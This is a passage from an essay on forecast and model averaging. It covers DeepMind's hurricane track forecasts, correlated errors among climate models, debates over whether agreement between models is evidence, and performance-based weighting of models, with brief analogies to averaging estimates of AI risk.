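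The results were more one-sided in the eastern Pacific. The consensus aids matched or slightly beat DeepMind in forecasts up to a day and a half ahead, but DeepMind beat all of them from two days onwards. At four days, its error was 56.7 nautical miles, compared with 81.5 for the corrected consensus.

One season is limited evidence. DeepMind's forecasts weren't available for the first two Atlantic storms, and the comparison at three days rests on 103 forecasts. Many of these were for the same storm six hours apart, so they amount to far fewer than 103 independent tests. But results from the 2026 season were similar. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, for storms up to 6 September in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind had smaller track errors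 than all other publicly available guidance, and at five days it did up to 30% better than the NHC's official forecast. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind was still outperforming the official forecast in mid-October.

By then DeepMind's model had also had a widely noticed success with Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, in October. According to Lowry, the older American and European ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late, while DeepMind's forecast three days ahead was within a few hours of the actual landfall time. The 2026 figures are preliminary, and most of the evidence must come from the Pacific, because NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms in the Atlantic, and only Isaias became a hurricane.

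DeepMind's lead on storm tracks does not extend to storm strength. On strength, it roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic in 2025, but the best consensus aids beat it in the eastern Pacific. The corrected consensus was also ahead on strength in the 2026 figures up to September. The AI version of the European model is a more extreme case, which WPLG Local 10 describes as similar to DeepMind on tracks in 2025 but worse than a simple baseline on strength. A forecaster who trusted that model on strength because it did well on tracks would have done badly.

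### Is DeepMind's forecast a single model?

The forecast that beat the consensus is itself the mean of 50 predictions, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which the system makes small, learned changes to its own neural networks so that each run gives a slightly different but plausible future. Google DeepMind reports in *WeatherNext* (2026) that it raised the number of predictions to 1,000 for the 2026 season.

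Averaging many runs of one system can help a great deal. The single run of the American global model missed Atlantic storms by 362 nautical miles at five days, while the average of that model family's ensemble missed by 192. The same kind of averaging made little difference in the eastern Pacific. As with repeated runs of one climate model, averaging reduces only the errors due to chance, not those built into the system.

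Runs of one system therefore vary less than a set of separately built models, which is normally a handicap. The American ensemble average did worse than the corrected consensus at every lead time in the table. DeepMind's average had the same handicap but did better than the consensus because the underlying system was so much better. Its developers trained it on decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, and they say it is still an open question why it does so well with such coarse data. The hurricane record supports averaging, but it also shows that one much better system can beat a consensus of weaker, more varied ones.

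The other models may still be useful to forecasters. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett argues that AI models and physics-based models complement each other because they make different types of errors. The rule about two forecasters gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. At four days in the eastern Pacific, the corrected consensus had an error about 1.4 times DeepMind's, or about twice as large when squared. That is under the limit of three, so an equal mixture of the two would have beaten DeepMind alone if their errors were unrelated. But their errors are surely related to some extent, since both depend on observations of the same storm, and even a moderate correlation would eliminate the gain.

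CIRA (2026), a research institute at Colorado State University that works with the centre, announced in April that the two were reworking the consensus aids to include DeepMind. By June, DeepMind was one of six inputs to the plain track consensus. If Franklin's comparison includes that revised average, then mixing DeepMind equally with five weaker models did worse than using it alone, which is an argument for unequal weights. In an interview for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the centre's director, Michael Brennan, defended blending, saying that every storm poses different challenges. For Isaias, DeepMind was best on the path, but the centre's blended forecast was better on the strength.

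Hurricane forecasters could discover that one system had pulled ahead only because storms keep arriving, which let them compare DeepMind with its rivals on more than a hundred forecasts in a single season. People who decompose the risk of an AI catastrophe have no similar record. One decomposition might be as far ahead of the rest as DeepMind is on hurricane tracks, and another might be as poor as the American model's single run at five days, but no series of catastrophes will ever reveal which is which. Averaging is therefore more attractive than it is for hurricanes, because its guarantee holds even when nobody knows which member is best. But if all the decompositions are wrong in the same direction, there will be no scores to reveal it.

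## How much does agreement between models show?

If twenty climate models all project that a region will get drier, most people will take the projection more seriously than if only one did. Climate scientists often reason this way too. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015) cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles whose authors drew confidence from agreement between models. But agreement is only strong evidence if the models could easily have disagreed. *On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) points out that running one model thirty times gives the same answer thirty times, whether the model is good or bad.

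### A formula for shared error

Averaging cannot remove shared error, and a short formula shows how quickly this limits the benefit of adding models. Suppose there are n models whose errors have an expected value of zero and the same variance s (the expected squared error). Suppose also that the errors of any two models have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Then the error variance of the models' average is

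s[(1 − r)/n + r]

To see why, we can split each model's error into a part that all the models share, with variance rs, and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s. Averaging n models divides the variance of the models' own parts by n, because those parts partly cancel. It doesn't reduce the shared part, which is the same in every model.

With 20 models, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5/20 + 0.5, or 0.525. Fully independent models would give 1/n, so 20 related models do about as well as 1/0.525, or 1.9, independent ones. That is their effective number. Adding more models hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below 0.5, which two independent models would already achieve. The effective number for other cases is:

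| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 20 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.1 between models' errors, which most people would consider small, makes a set of 20 models only about as informative as seven independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to any set of estimates, including estimates of AI risk.

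Shared error also makes the average look more reliable than it is. The models disagree only because of the errors they don't share, which have a variance of 0.5 in the example. Someone who assumed the 20 models were independent would divide this by 20 and get an error variance of 0.025 for the average. The true variance is 0.525, which is 21 times larger, so their error bars should be about four and a half times wider.

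### How are climate models related?

Nobody can calculate r for projections of 2090 yet, because the errors aren't known. Researchers have to look for indirect signs that models will make the same mistakes, and shared code is the most obvious one. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. Few groups publish their source code, so the family tree is based on papers, CMIP's records and modelling centres' websites. It focuses on the code for the atmosphere.

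Modelling groups often copy an existing model, change parts of it and give it a new name. New Zealand's model, for example, shares much of its development with the British models, though its developers concentrated on reducing errors over the Southern Ocean. Someone who saw only the names would think these models were unrelated. Kuma and colleagues expect models with open source code or broad licences to have more descendants because other groups can get hold of them, so the most widely copied code isn't necessarily the best. They also found that some families of related models tend to run warmer or colder than the rest, so a family with many members can shift the ensemble's average.

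Groups also share individual parts. Climate models from Britain, France, Italy and Canada all use NEMO, an ocean model maintained by a European consortium. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Julien Boé that counted how many major components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models shared. Models with more shared components gave more similar results, and even one identical component had a measurable effect.

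Another approach compares the models' output instead of their code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similar their temperature or rainfall patterns were in control runs. The groups matched many known relationships, such as models from the same institution or successive versions of one model. But output is an imperfect guide to ancestry. Kuma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers could not reconstruct the complete family tree from output, even for much simpler models of water flow that had been assembled from known parts.

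### How many climate models are there really?

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to measure the overlap directly, using models' errors in simulating the recent climate as a substitute for their errors in projecting the future one. They compared 24 models from CMIP's third phase with observations from 1979 to 1999, on 35 quantities such as temperature, cloud, rainfall and wind. They mapped each model's errors for each quantity, then calculated how similar each pair of models' maps were.

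The models' error maps were similar. The average correlation between two models' errors was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity, and was among the highest for rainfall and cloudiness. For rainfall from December to February, the correlation between a model's error map and the average error map of all the models ranged from 0.52 for the most unusual model to 0.81 for the most typical.

To turn the correlations into a number of models, Pennell and Reichler arranged them in a 24 by 24 table and found its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the models' combined error lies in each of 24 unrelated patterns:

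effective number = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

If the models' errors were unrelated, all 24 eigenvalues would be 1, and the formula would give 24²/24 = 24. If the errors were identical, one eigenvalue would be 24 and the rest 0, and the formula would give 1. The actual result was between three and four.

They also repeated the calculation after removing from each map the error pattern that the models shared. The effective number rose to about 7.5, and another method, based on correlations between errors at distant places, gave about 9. People often quote this result as "about eight". But the lower figure, calculated before the shared error was removed, is more relevant for judging the accuracy of an average, because averaging doesn't remove that error.

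Even three or four may be too high for that purpose. The eigenvalue formula uses the squares of the correlations, which are smaller than the correlations. If every pair of the 24 models had a correlation of 0.5, the formula would give an effective count of about 3.6, but averaging the models would be only as accurate as averaging 1.9 independent models.

Closely related models explain little of this. Nine pairs of models had especially similar errors, and each pair came from one centre or shared code. But leaving out six of those models raised the effective number of models by less than 10%, so giving near-copies less weight would solve only a small part of the problem. Pennell and Reichler suggest that models from apparently unrelated groups still make similar mistakes because the groups work in similar ways, with similar grids and approximate formulas. They estimated that one more model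 of the same kind would have added only 1 to 1.5% to the information in the ensemble, whereas an independent one would have added about 4%.

All of this concerns only the average climate of the recent past. Several studies have found little relationship between how well a model reproduces that climate and how well it reproduces trends. Similar errors in simulating today's rainfall are a reason to suspect similar errors in projected warming, but not proof of them.

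Annan and Hargreaves object to converting an ensemble into a smaller number of independent models. If the 24 models were equivalent to eight independent ones, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all eight would miss on the same side would be only 1 in 128. The models' full range for climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then have an over 99% chance of containing the true value. Annan and Hargreaves find this far too confident, given the limitations that all climate models share.

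The effective number of independent models depends on the question. If 19 models have errors that follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is as accurate as that of 1.9 independent models. But all 19 miss on the same side only one time in ten, whereas two independent models would do so half the time. (All 19 are too high when the error they share outweighs every model's own error. At a correlation of 0.5, this is as likely as one particular draw being the largest of 20 from the same bell curve, which is one chance in 20. Being too low is equally likely.) So an effective number that is right for the accuracy of the average can be badly wrong for the chance that the truth lies outside the models' range.

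### What would independence mean?

Climate scientists agree that their models aren't independent, but they disagree about what independence would mean. The most demanding definition treats each model's error as a separate random draw that is zero on average. Annan and Hargreaves show that nineteen such models would have been enough to put climate sensitivity at 3.2°C, give or take 0.3, with 95% confidence. Scientists could then reach any precision they liked by building more models, without learning anything new about the climate. Real ensembles don't behave like this, because their average has a bias that doesn't shrink as more models are added.

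Another definition treats models as independent if different people developed them along separate paths. Abramowitz and colleagues consider this hard to apply in practice because the models' histories are poorly documented. The definition also has a problem in principle, because models ought to resemble each other where the evidence is good. Two models' shared use of the standard equations for moving air doesn't count against their independence. Models should be judged independent by whether they make different choices where observations leave room for choice, for instance in their formulas for clouds.

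Some researchers instead define independence as the distance between models' results. This is much easier to measure, and researchers can include observations in the comparison as if they were another model. But two models may give similar results because both are accurate, and a method that discounts similar models would then give them less weight despite their accuracy. Models can also reach the same result through different mechanisms.

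Annan and Hargreaves prefer a definition of independence from probability theory. Two models are independent if someone who already knows the ensemble as a whole would not change their prediction of one model's results after seeing the other's. To test this, they imagined a researcher who has unlabelled results from 24 models and must guess which set belongs to CSIRO3.0, an Australian model. Each set has a probability of about 4%. If the researcher then sees the results of its successor, CSIRO3.5, they should favour the sets that look similar to those results. Over nine pairs of models from the same institutions, this strategy typically gave the right answer a probability of about 9%. The related models were therefore not independent, although one model's results were a fairly weak clue to the other's.

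This definition is precise, but it makes independence depend on what the researcher knows. Someone who didn't know that two models were related would have no reason to change their prediction, so they would count the models as independent. The definition also takes the ensemble as given, so it can identify related models but not an error that every model shares.

### Does agreement count as evidence?

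Philosophers call agreement across models robustness. Harris and Frigg (2022), in *Climate models and robustness analysis*, describe the associated rule that scientists should regard a hypothesis as well supported if a sufficiently diverse set of models agrees on it. It is difficult to explain why scientists should follow this rule.

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic defence of treating agreement between models as evidence in 1966, when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every ecological model leaves things out, so Levins suggested studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a central biological assumption. If they all reach a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

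In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the idea that agreement between models is evidence that a result is true. Comparing models with one another involves no new data, so they did not see how it could confirm anything about the world. They also asked what "independent" could mean for models that share assumptions by design. If scientists knew that one model in the set was true, any result common to all of them would also have to be true, but they almost never know this. Levins replied that data enter through the evidence for the shared assumption and for the various assumptions used with it.

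Agreement is much easier to defend as evidence between measurements than between models. In the early 20th century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods relied on different phenomena and could go wrong in different ways, so it would have been an extraordinary coincidence for them to agree on a wrong value. Climate models that share code, formulas and habits of work can make the same error and so agree on a wrong value.

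Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asked what scientists would need to know for agreement between climate models to carry special weight. They might know that the ensemble very probably contains at least one model good enough to answer the question, in which case an answer shared by all the models is very probably right. But an ensemble of opportunity doesn't sample the plausible designs systematically, and nobody knows the full range of those designs. Parker also considered arguments based on probability, such as Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if its members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Scientists can't show that climate models meet those conditions either. Parker concluded that agreement on an open question about the future does not by itself justify much more confidence,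 though there may still be plenty of other evidence for what the models agree on.

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that this standard is too strict. Even closely related models can provide good evidence on a yes-or-no question if they do better than chance. He imagines ten models, each 1.5 times as likely to indicate that a hypothesis is true when it is true as when it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Dethier then divides by five to allow for the possibility that a shared fault explains their agreement. Someone who began at 50% should then put the odds at nearly 12 to 1, which is over 90% confidence.

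The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on dividing by five. It would take about six independent models to give odds of 12 to 1. If the ten models were copies of one another, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1. If they were as informative as two independent models, the odds would be 2.25 to 1, and confidence would rise from 50% to 69%. Dethier therefore has a good case that agreement is evidence, but a weaker case that it is strong evidence.

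He also identifies a limit on what agreement can show, even among excellent models. If every model puts climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also puts it between 1 and 5°C. Agreement can't show which range to prefer, because the models agree on both. Scientists have to look at how the results are distributed to choose between them. Most open questions in climate science are about the size of an effect rather than whether it exists.

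### Lloyd's causal core

Lloyd accepts that Orzack and Sober were probably right to criticise inferring a prediction directly from agreement between models. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* instead argues that a family of models can support the causal explanation they share, which Lloyd calls the causal core. For climate models, this is the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat.

The main example is a pair of experiments in the IPCC's 2007 report, in which two groups of models each largely agreed among themselves but only one group came close to the observed warming. Fourteen models that included greenhouse gases, in 58 simulations, reproduced the 20th century's warming of about 0.8°C fairly well. Five models run with only natural causes, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, produced temperatures that were too low.

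The evidence behind the successful group sets it apart. John Tyndall's laboratory experiments in the 19th century had already shown how greenhouse gases absorb heat. Observations support many of the surrounding assumptions that differ between models, such as the formulas for clouds and ocean mixing. The models also reproduce details that other causes would not produce, including the pattern of temperature change at different heights. According to Lloyd, the shared core's success in many different settings is a reason to believe in it, and therefore to put more trust in predictions that follow from it.

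This argument supports the cause more strongly than the size of its effect. In 2007, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl pointed out that models with different climate sensitivities all matched the 20th century's warming. The more sensitive models tended to use a smaller net human influence on the climate, largely because they included more cooling from air pollution. A model can therefore have the right core and match past warming but still be far wrong about future warming.

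### Ruling out rival explanations

The philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Eric Winsberg take a different approach that doesn't need a general definition of independence. In *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, Winsberg proposes that an additional line of evidence supports a hypothesis when it rules out a plausible alternative explanation. For example, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water, and one explanation was that they were alive. Looking at more pollen would not have ruled that out, but seeing powdered rock jiggle in the same way did, because rock isn't alive.

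By this standard, a new climate model is valuable if it differs from the others in whatever researchers suspect is causing the result. Two models that share 90% of their code might still make a useful comparison if they differ in a doubtful cloud formula. But a model that a separate team wrote from scratch adds little if it uses the same cloud formula as the others. The weakness of this approach is that researchers can only rule out explanations they have thought of.

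### Two test cases

Every climate model warms when greenhouse gases increase. Levins would call this result robust because it holds across models with different grids and different representations of clouds and the ocean. Orzack and Sober could answer that the agreement proves little. Programmers built heat absorption by greenhouse gases into every model, so we would expect all of them to warm.

They would have a point, but the case for greenhouse warming rests on laboratory evidence and the observed pattern of warming, as Lloyd's account would suggest, rather than on agreement between models. Parker's doubts concern hypotheses that scientists don't already consider very likely or very unlikely, so they don't apply here. Winsberg's approach also works well. Simulations without greenhouse gases rule out the sun and volcanoes as the cause, and comparisons between models rule out a quirk of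 one cloud formula. Other studies attribute the warming to greenhouse gases without using climate models directly, which rules out a fault that all the models share, and adding more models could not have done that.

Now suppose that 18 out of 20 models project less summer rain in some farming region by 2080. For Levins, their agreement would be some evidence if the 18 models differed in the assumptions that matter for rain, especially the formulas for rising moist air. Pennell and Reichler's error maps give reason to doubt that they do, because the models made such similar mistakes about present rainfall. Parker's argument also applies fully here, because the question is open and nobody can assume that even one of the 20 models is good enough to answer it.

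Lloyd's defence helps only a little here, because confidence in the models' causal core doesn't carry over to everything they compute from it. The core is well supported, and so is the physics by which warmer air can hold more water vapour. But whether this particular region dries out depends largely on shifts in winds and storms, for which there is no equivalent of Tyndall's experiments.

Winsberg's approach is the most useful one for the rainfall projection because researchers can act on it. They can list reasons 18 models might agree on a drying that won't happen. Perhaps most of the models use related formulas for rising air, or their grids flatten a mountain range that steers the rain. Perhaps they all get the pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific wrong, as recent observations suggest they might. Researchers can then test these possibilities by swapping the formula, refining the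 grid and imposing a different ocean pattern. If the region still dries in every test, that is stronger evidence for the projection than agreement from another 20 models from the same families.

An omission shared by all the models is harder to detect. Dethier, who is otherwise optimistic about agreement, concedes that regional models have had this problem. One of his examples is a 2019 study by Clemens Schwingshackl and colleagues, which found that regional climate models underestimate future warming because they leave out how plants respond to extra carbon dioxide. Plants lose less water when the air contains more carbon dioxide, so there is less evaporation to cool the land. Any number of models that omit this process could agree closely and still project too little warming.

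## Should every model count equally?

Climate models share code and mistakes, and some simulate the climate much better than others. Yet researchers usually give each model the same weight when they average them. Climate scientists call this model democracy, or "one model, one vote". Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, list its assumptions, none of which is strictly true: the models are reasonably independent and equally plausible, they are scattered around the truth, and their range matches the real uncertainty.

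Model democracy lasted partly because nobody could agree on an alternative. Weighting models requires deciding which ones are better, and a model that simulates monsoons well may simulate sea ice badly. Excluding models was also politically difficult, because some people consider it inappropriate for an international assessment. And for a long time equal weighting did little visible harm. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2021) points out in *#NotAllModels* that the models in CMIP's fifth phase had climate sensitivities of 2.1 to 4.6°C, which happened to be close to the range of 2 to 4.5°C that scientists considered reasonable on other grounds.

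### Weighting by performance and independence

Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula that gives a model less weight if it matches observations poorly or if it resembles other models in the set. The weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum runs over all the other models j. Researchers then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

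The top of the fraction measures performance. Dᵢ is the distance between the model and observations, such as the typical difference between its temperature map and the observed one. The constant σ_D determines how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. If σ_D is 0.4, a model at a distance of 0.4 scores exp(−1), or 0.37, and a model twice as far away scores exp(−4), or 0.018, which is about 20 times smaller.

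The denominator is the number of times the model effectively appears in the set. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and σ_S determines how close two models must be to count as similar. If no other model is similar, every term in the sum is close to 0 and the denominator is about 1, so the model's weight barely changes. If the set contains an exact copy of the model, the distance between the two is 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. The denominator is then 2, and each copy gets half the weight it would get alone.

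Suppose two equally good and very different models project 2°C and 3°C of warming, averaging 2.5°C. If somebody submits a copy of the warmer model, the plain average rises to 2.67°C. The formula gives the two identical models a quarter of the weight each and the other model half, so the average stays at 2.5°C.

Like any discount for similarity, this one could give too little weight to models that agree because they are accurate. Knutti and colleagues reply that, on the measures they used, models were much further from observations than duplicates were from each other. They also found that the strength of the discount barely affected the results.

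They tried the formula on September sea ice in the Arctic, where equal weights are hard to defend because some models have almost no ice today and others have more in 2100 than the real Arctic has now. Under a fairly moderate emissions scenario, the full set of models left it unclear whether the Arctic would be nearly free of September ice by 2100, whereas the weighted set suggested that it would be.

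### Testing the weights on a pretend Earth

Nobody can yet check a weighted projection for 2090 against observations, so Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, tested the method against simulated futures. They treated a model from CMIP's fifth phase as the real world and used its simulation of 1980 to 2014 as the "observations" for weighting 33 newer models. Then they checked whether the weighted set predicted the older model's future warming better than the unweighted set did. They repeated this with 27 older models, each time leaving out the newer models most closely related to the one treated as real.

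Weighting improved the forecasts by about 17% on average, on a score that covers a forecast's whole range, not just its centre. It made them worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. The worst case was a Japanese model, MIROC-ESM. Weights based on its past shifted the forecast towards less warming, but MIROC-ESM went on to warm by more than the unweighted average.

This is decent evidence that a model's past contains some information about its future. It is weaker evidence about the real climate, because the test always used another climate model in place of reality. If both generations of models leave out the same process, the weights can pass this test and still fail on Earth.

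The same kind of test helps researchers choose σ_D. A very small value would give nearly all the weight to a few models and make the projected range too narrow. Brunner and colleagues used the smallest value for which the range meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so in tests that treated other models' output as the truth.

They then calculated weights from real observations. Half of each model's performance score came from its temperature trend, and the other half from its patterns of temperature and air pressure and how much these vary from year to year. The best model got about four times its equal share, and the worst three less than a twentieth of theirs. Under the highest emissions scenario, the weighting lowered average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7°C above the 1995–2014 level.

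The check for duplicates also worked roughly as intended. When Brunner and colleagues added a second run of a very unusual model as if it were a separate model, the original lost almost half its weight. When they did the same with a German model that already had several related models in the set, the original lost only about 20%, and most of the other models that lost weight shared components with it.

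### The hot models

Brunner and colleagues' average fell because several of the models that warm the most received very little weight. These "hot models" were a new problem in CMIP6, where the models' range no longer matched the other evidence. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation.

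A model isn't wrong just because its results are unusual. Katzenberger and colleagues note that the IPCC's 2001 report discarded two models because they projected extreme warming, which is a poor reason if the others agree only because they are related. The case against the hot models in CMIP6 was better because it drew on evidence from outside the ensemble. Many of them reproduced past temperatures poorly. Those tested on the last ice age also had trouble simulating it, and a model that reacts too strongly to carbon dioxide tends to make the ice age too cold. A large review in 2020 combined historical observations, evidence from ancient climates and studies of physical processes such as cloud formation, and concluded that the range of plausible climate sensitivities should be narrower. The IPCC's 2021 report put climate sensitivity at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

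So for the first time, the IPCC replaced the plain average of the models in its main temperature projections. It averaged three studies that had weighted or adjusted the models using observed warming, and combined the result with a simple climate model tuned to the new sensitivity range. Depending on the scenario, this "assessed warming" for 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average, or 15 to 29% less warming relative to 2015–2020.

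The IPCC provided assessed projections only for global temperature and sea level, but someone studying crop failures in Kenya needs daily heat and rainfall for Kenya, which come only from the full models. Many such studies went on averaging all the models. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and others, drew attention to this problem, and they set out a simple screen in Carbon Brief. It uses the transient climate response, which is how much a model has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if the concentration rises by 1% a year. Researchers keep only the models between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. This removes about 40% of the models, and the average of the rest closely matches the IPCC's assessed warming. A similar screen based on climate sensitivity would remove 60%.

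Hausfather and colleagues recommended keeping the hot models to study severe outcomes. They put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C at more than 5%, and a city planning its flood defences may care more about that possibility than about the most likely outcome. But they argued that there were too many hot models, so an average of all the models gave too much influence to a possible but unlikely climate. They recommended using the screened set to study likely outcomes.

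The hot models may also be good at things unrelated to their sensitivity. Drought projections for the American Southwest, for example, vary a lot between models for reasons other than sensitivity. Researchers can keep this information by comparing models at the same level of warming instead of in the same year. A hot model may reach 2°C in 2040 and another model in 2055, but each can show what a 2°C world looks like. Researchers then have to estimate separately when the world will reach 2°C.

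### Can past performance identify the best models?

The main objection to weighting is that nobody knows how to infer a model's future accuracy from how well it simulates the past. Katzenberger and colleagues cite research that found only a weak correlation between how well models reproduce the past and how much change they project. If good and bad models project similar changes, favouring the good ones will not narrow the range of projections much. The processes that matter may also change as the world warms, so a model could be right about the past and wrong about the future, or the reverse.

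Rankings also depend on the measure used. Schmidt notes that most of the models with a sensitivity above 5°C came from highly respected groups, including the British and Canadian centres, and that these groups' models match the average climate of recent decades very well. But in Brunner and colleagues' ranking, which relies heavily on the temperature trend, a British model and a Canadian one were among the bottom three. Researchers who care about average climate and researchers who care about trends could therefore reasonably treat the same model in opposite ways. Knutti and colleagues think researchers should ask which models are adequate for a particular question rather than which model is best. The same model can then get a high weight for sea ice and a low one for rainfall.

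Weights can also fit the data too closely. Schmidt recalls that the IPCC's previous report used observations to constrain only one projection, of sea ice area, and that this projection turned out to be overfitted because it hadn't properly accounted for natural variability. Some weighting schemes also give less weight to models that differ from the average, which penalises a model if it differs because it is the only one to include an important process.

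### Evidence against the low-sensitivity models

Since 2025, several studies have suggested that researchers may have given the hot models too little weight. Some of the evidence comes from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and what it sends back to space. Satellites have measured it since the early 2000s, and it has been growing.

The total energy imbalance is a poor test of climate sensitivity. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found no clear relationship between a model's sensitivity and its trend in the total, but they did find one when they separated sunlight from heat. As a planet warms, it loses snow, ice and often cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight, but its warmer surface also emits more heat. Both changes are larger in a more sensitive model,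 and they partly cancel. Suppose one model absorbs 7 more units of sunlight and emits 4 more units of heat, while another absorbs 4 more and emits 1 more. The imbalance grows by 3 in both models despite these differences.

From 2001 to 2023, satellites recorded large changes in both sunlight and heat. Models with a sensitivity of about 2.9°C or less did not reproduce them, and the mismatch was clearest for models below 2.5°C. This counts against the bottom of the IPCC's likely range. But for each degree of warming, the observed increase in absorbed sunlight was larger than in any CMIP6 model, so the more sensitive models may be closer to the observations without being right about the cause.

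In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) re-examined the temperature record that had counted against the hot models. Recent cooling of the eastern Pacific has slowed global warming. If that was partly chance, weighting models by their match to the record unfairly favored those that warmed slowly over those that warmed faster. After using a statistical method to filter out natural variability, Gyuleva and colleagues estimated a transient climate response of 1.9 to 2.6°C. The 2022 screen keeps models between 1.4 and 2.2°C. If the new range is right, that screen drops some of the most realistic models and keeps some that warm too little.

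Knutti, who helped develop the weighting formula, co-wrote the study. The result depends on the assumption that natural variability explains part of the Pacific pattern. If the models instead share a fault in how they simulate the Pacific, past warming may be a poor guide to which models to trust, whichever ones it favors.

*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) also projected more warming than the unweighted models did. It estimated how much each of 37 CMIP6 models warms per tonne of carbon dioxide, then weighted the models by how well that relationship fitted observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024. The weighted average was 0.58°C per trillion tonnes, compared with the IPCC's 0.45°C. Brunner and colleagues had weighted models from the same generation and got less warming than the unweighted average.

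I would expect some difference, because the two studies used different methods and different years.

 

Nine years is also a short record for ranking 37 models. Under Jiang and colleagues' formula, a model with twice the squared errors of another gets about 1/23 of its weight, so a single strong El Niño could change the ranking. Watson-Parris and colleagues use the same decade more cautiously. In an idealised test, adding the years from 2015 to 2025 roughly halved the variance of projected warming for 2050. But they argue that one global temperature figure cannot reliably rank models, so they use it only to flag models inconsistent with what happened.

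### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists noticed long ago that a simple average of forecasts often beats a weighted average that uses weights calculated to be the best. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, because equal weights are one of the options, so the best weights can never do worse than equal weights. The usual explanation is that statisticians have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and their estimates are wrong.

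Suppose two forecasters are unbiased, their errors are unrelated, and their error variances are 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give a combined variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse. In general, if the weight on the better forecaster misses the ideal by some amount m, the variance is

0.6 + 2.5m²

Equal weights always miss the best weights by 0.1. If the statistician has only ten past forecasts from each person, and the errors follow a bell curve, the estimated weight will typically miss by about 0.15. The combined forecast's variance will then be about 0.66, which is worse than a plain average would give. With 40 past forecasts, the typical miss shrinks to about 0.08, and the estimated weights do slightly better than a plain average.

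The problem gets worse with more forecasters. Finding the best weights for 20 of them also requires estimating how the errors of 190 pairs are related. But when one forecaster is far worse, as in the earlier example with variances of 1 and 5, the best weights are 83% and 17%, and even a rough estimate of them will beat an equal split. This supports a proposal, cited by Katzenberger and colleagues, to remove only the severely unrealistic models and leave the others alone.

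Hurricane forecasters have enough past storms to make weighting models worthwhile, and in 2025 their corrected consensus beat the plain one on Atlantic tracks. Climate modellers cannot yet check forecasts of the 2090s against what happened, so they have to use indirect measures, which may not be relevant.

Knutti and colleagues argue that weighting models by irrelevant measures does little harm, because it amounts to weighting them at random, which hardly changes the average unless there are few models. But AI risk has only a handful of well-developed decompositions. If someone gave one of four equally good, independent decompositions 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, for reasons unrelated to their quality, the result would be about as accurate as an equal average of two.

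### Model democracy in 2026

Katzenberger and colleagues found that most studies still use a simple average, although Schmidt wrote in 2021 that the IPCC's report had "finally buried" model democracy. Watson-Parris and colleagues say that equal weighting persists despite growing evidence that it isn't the best approach. They see no consensus on how observations of today's climate should constrain projections in general, and robust methods for rainfall, winds and extremes are still lacking.

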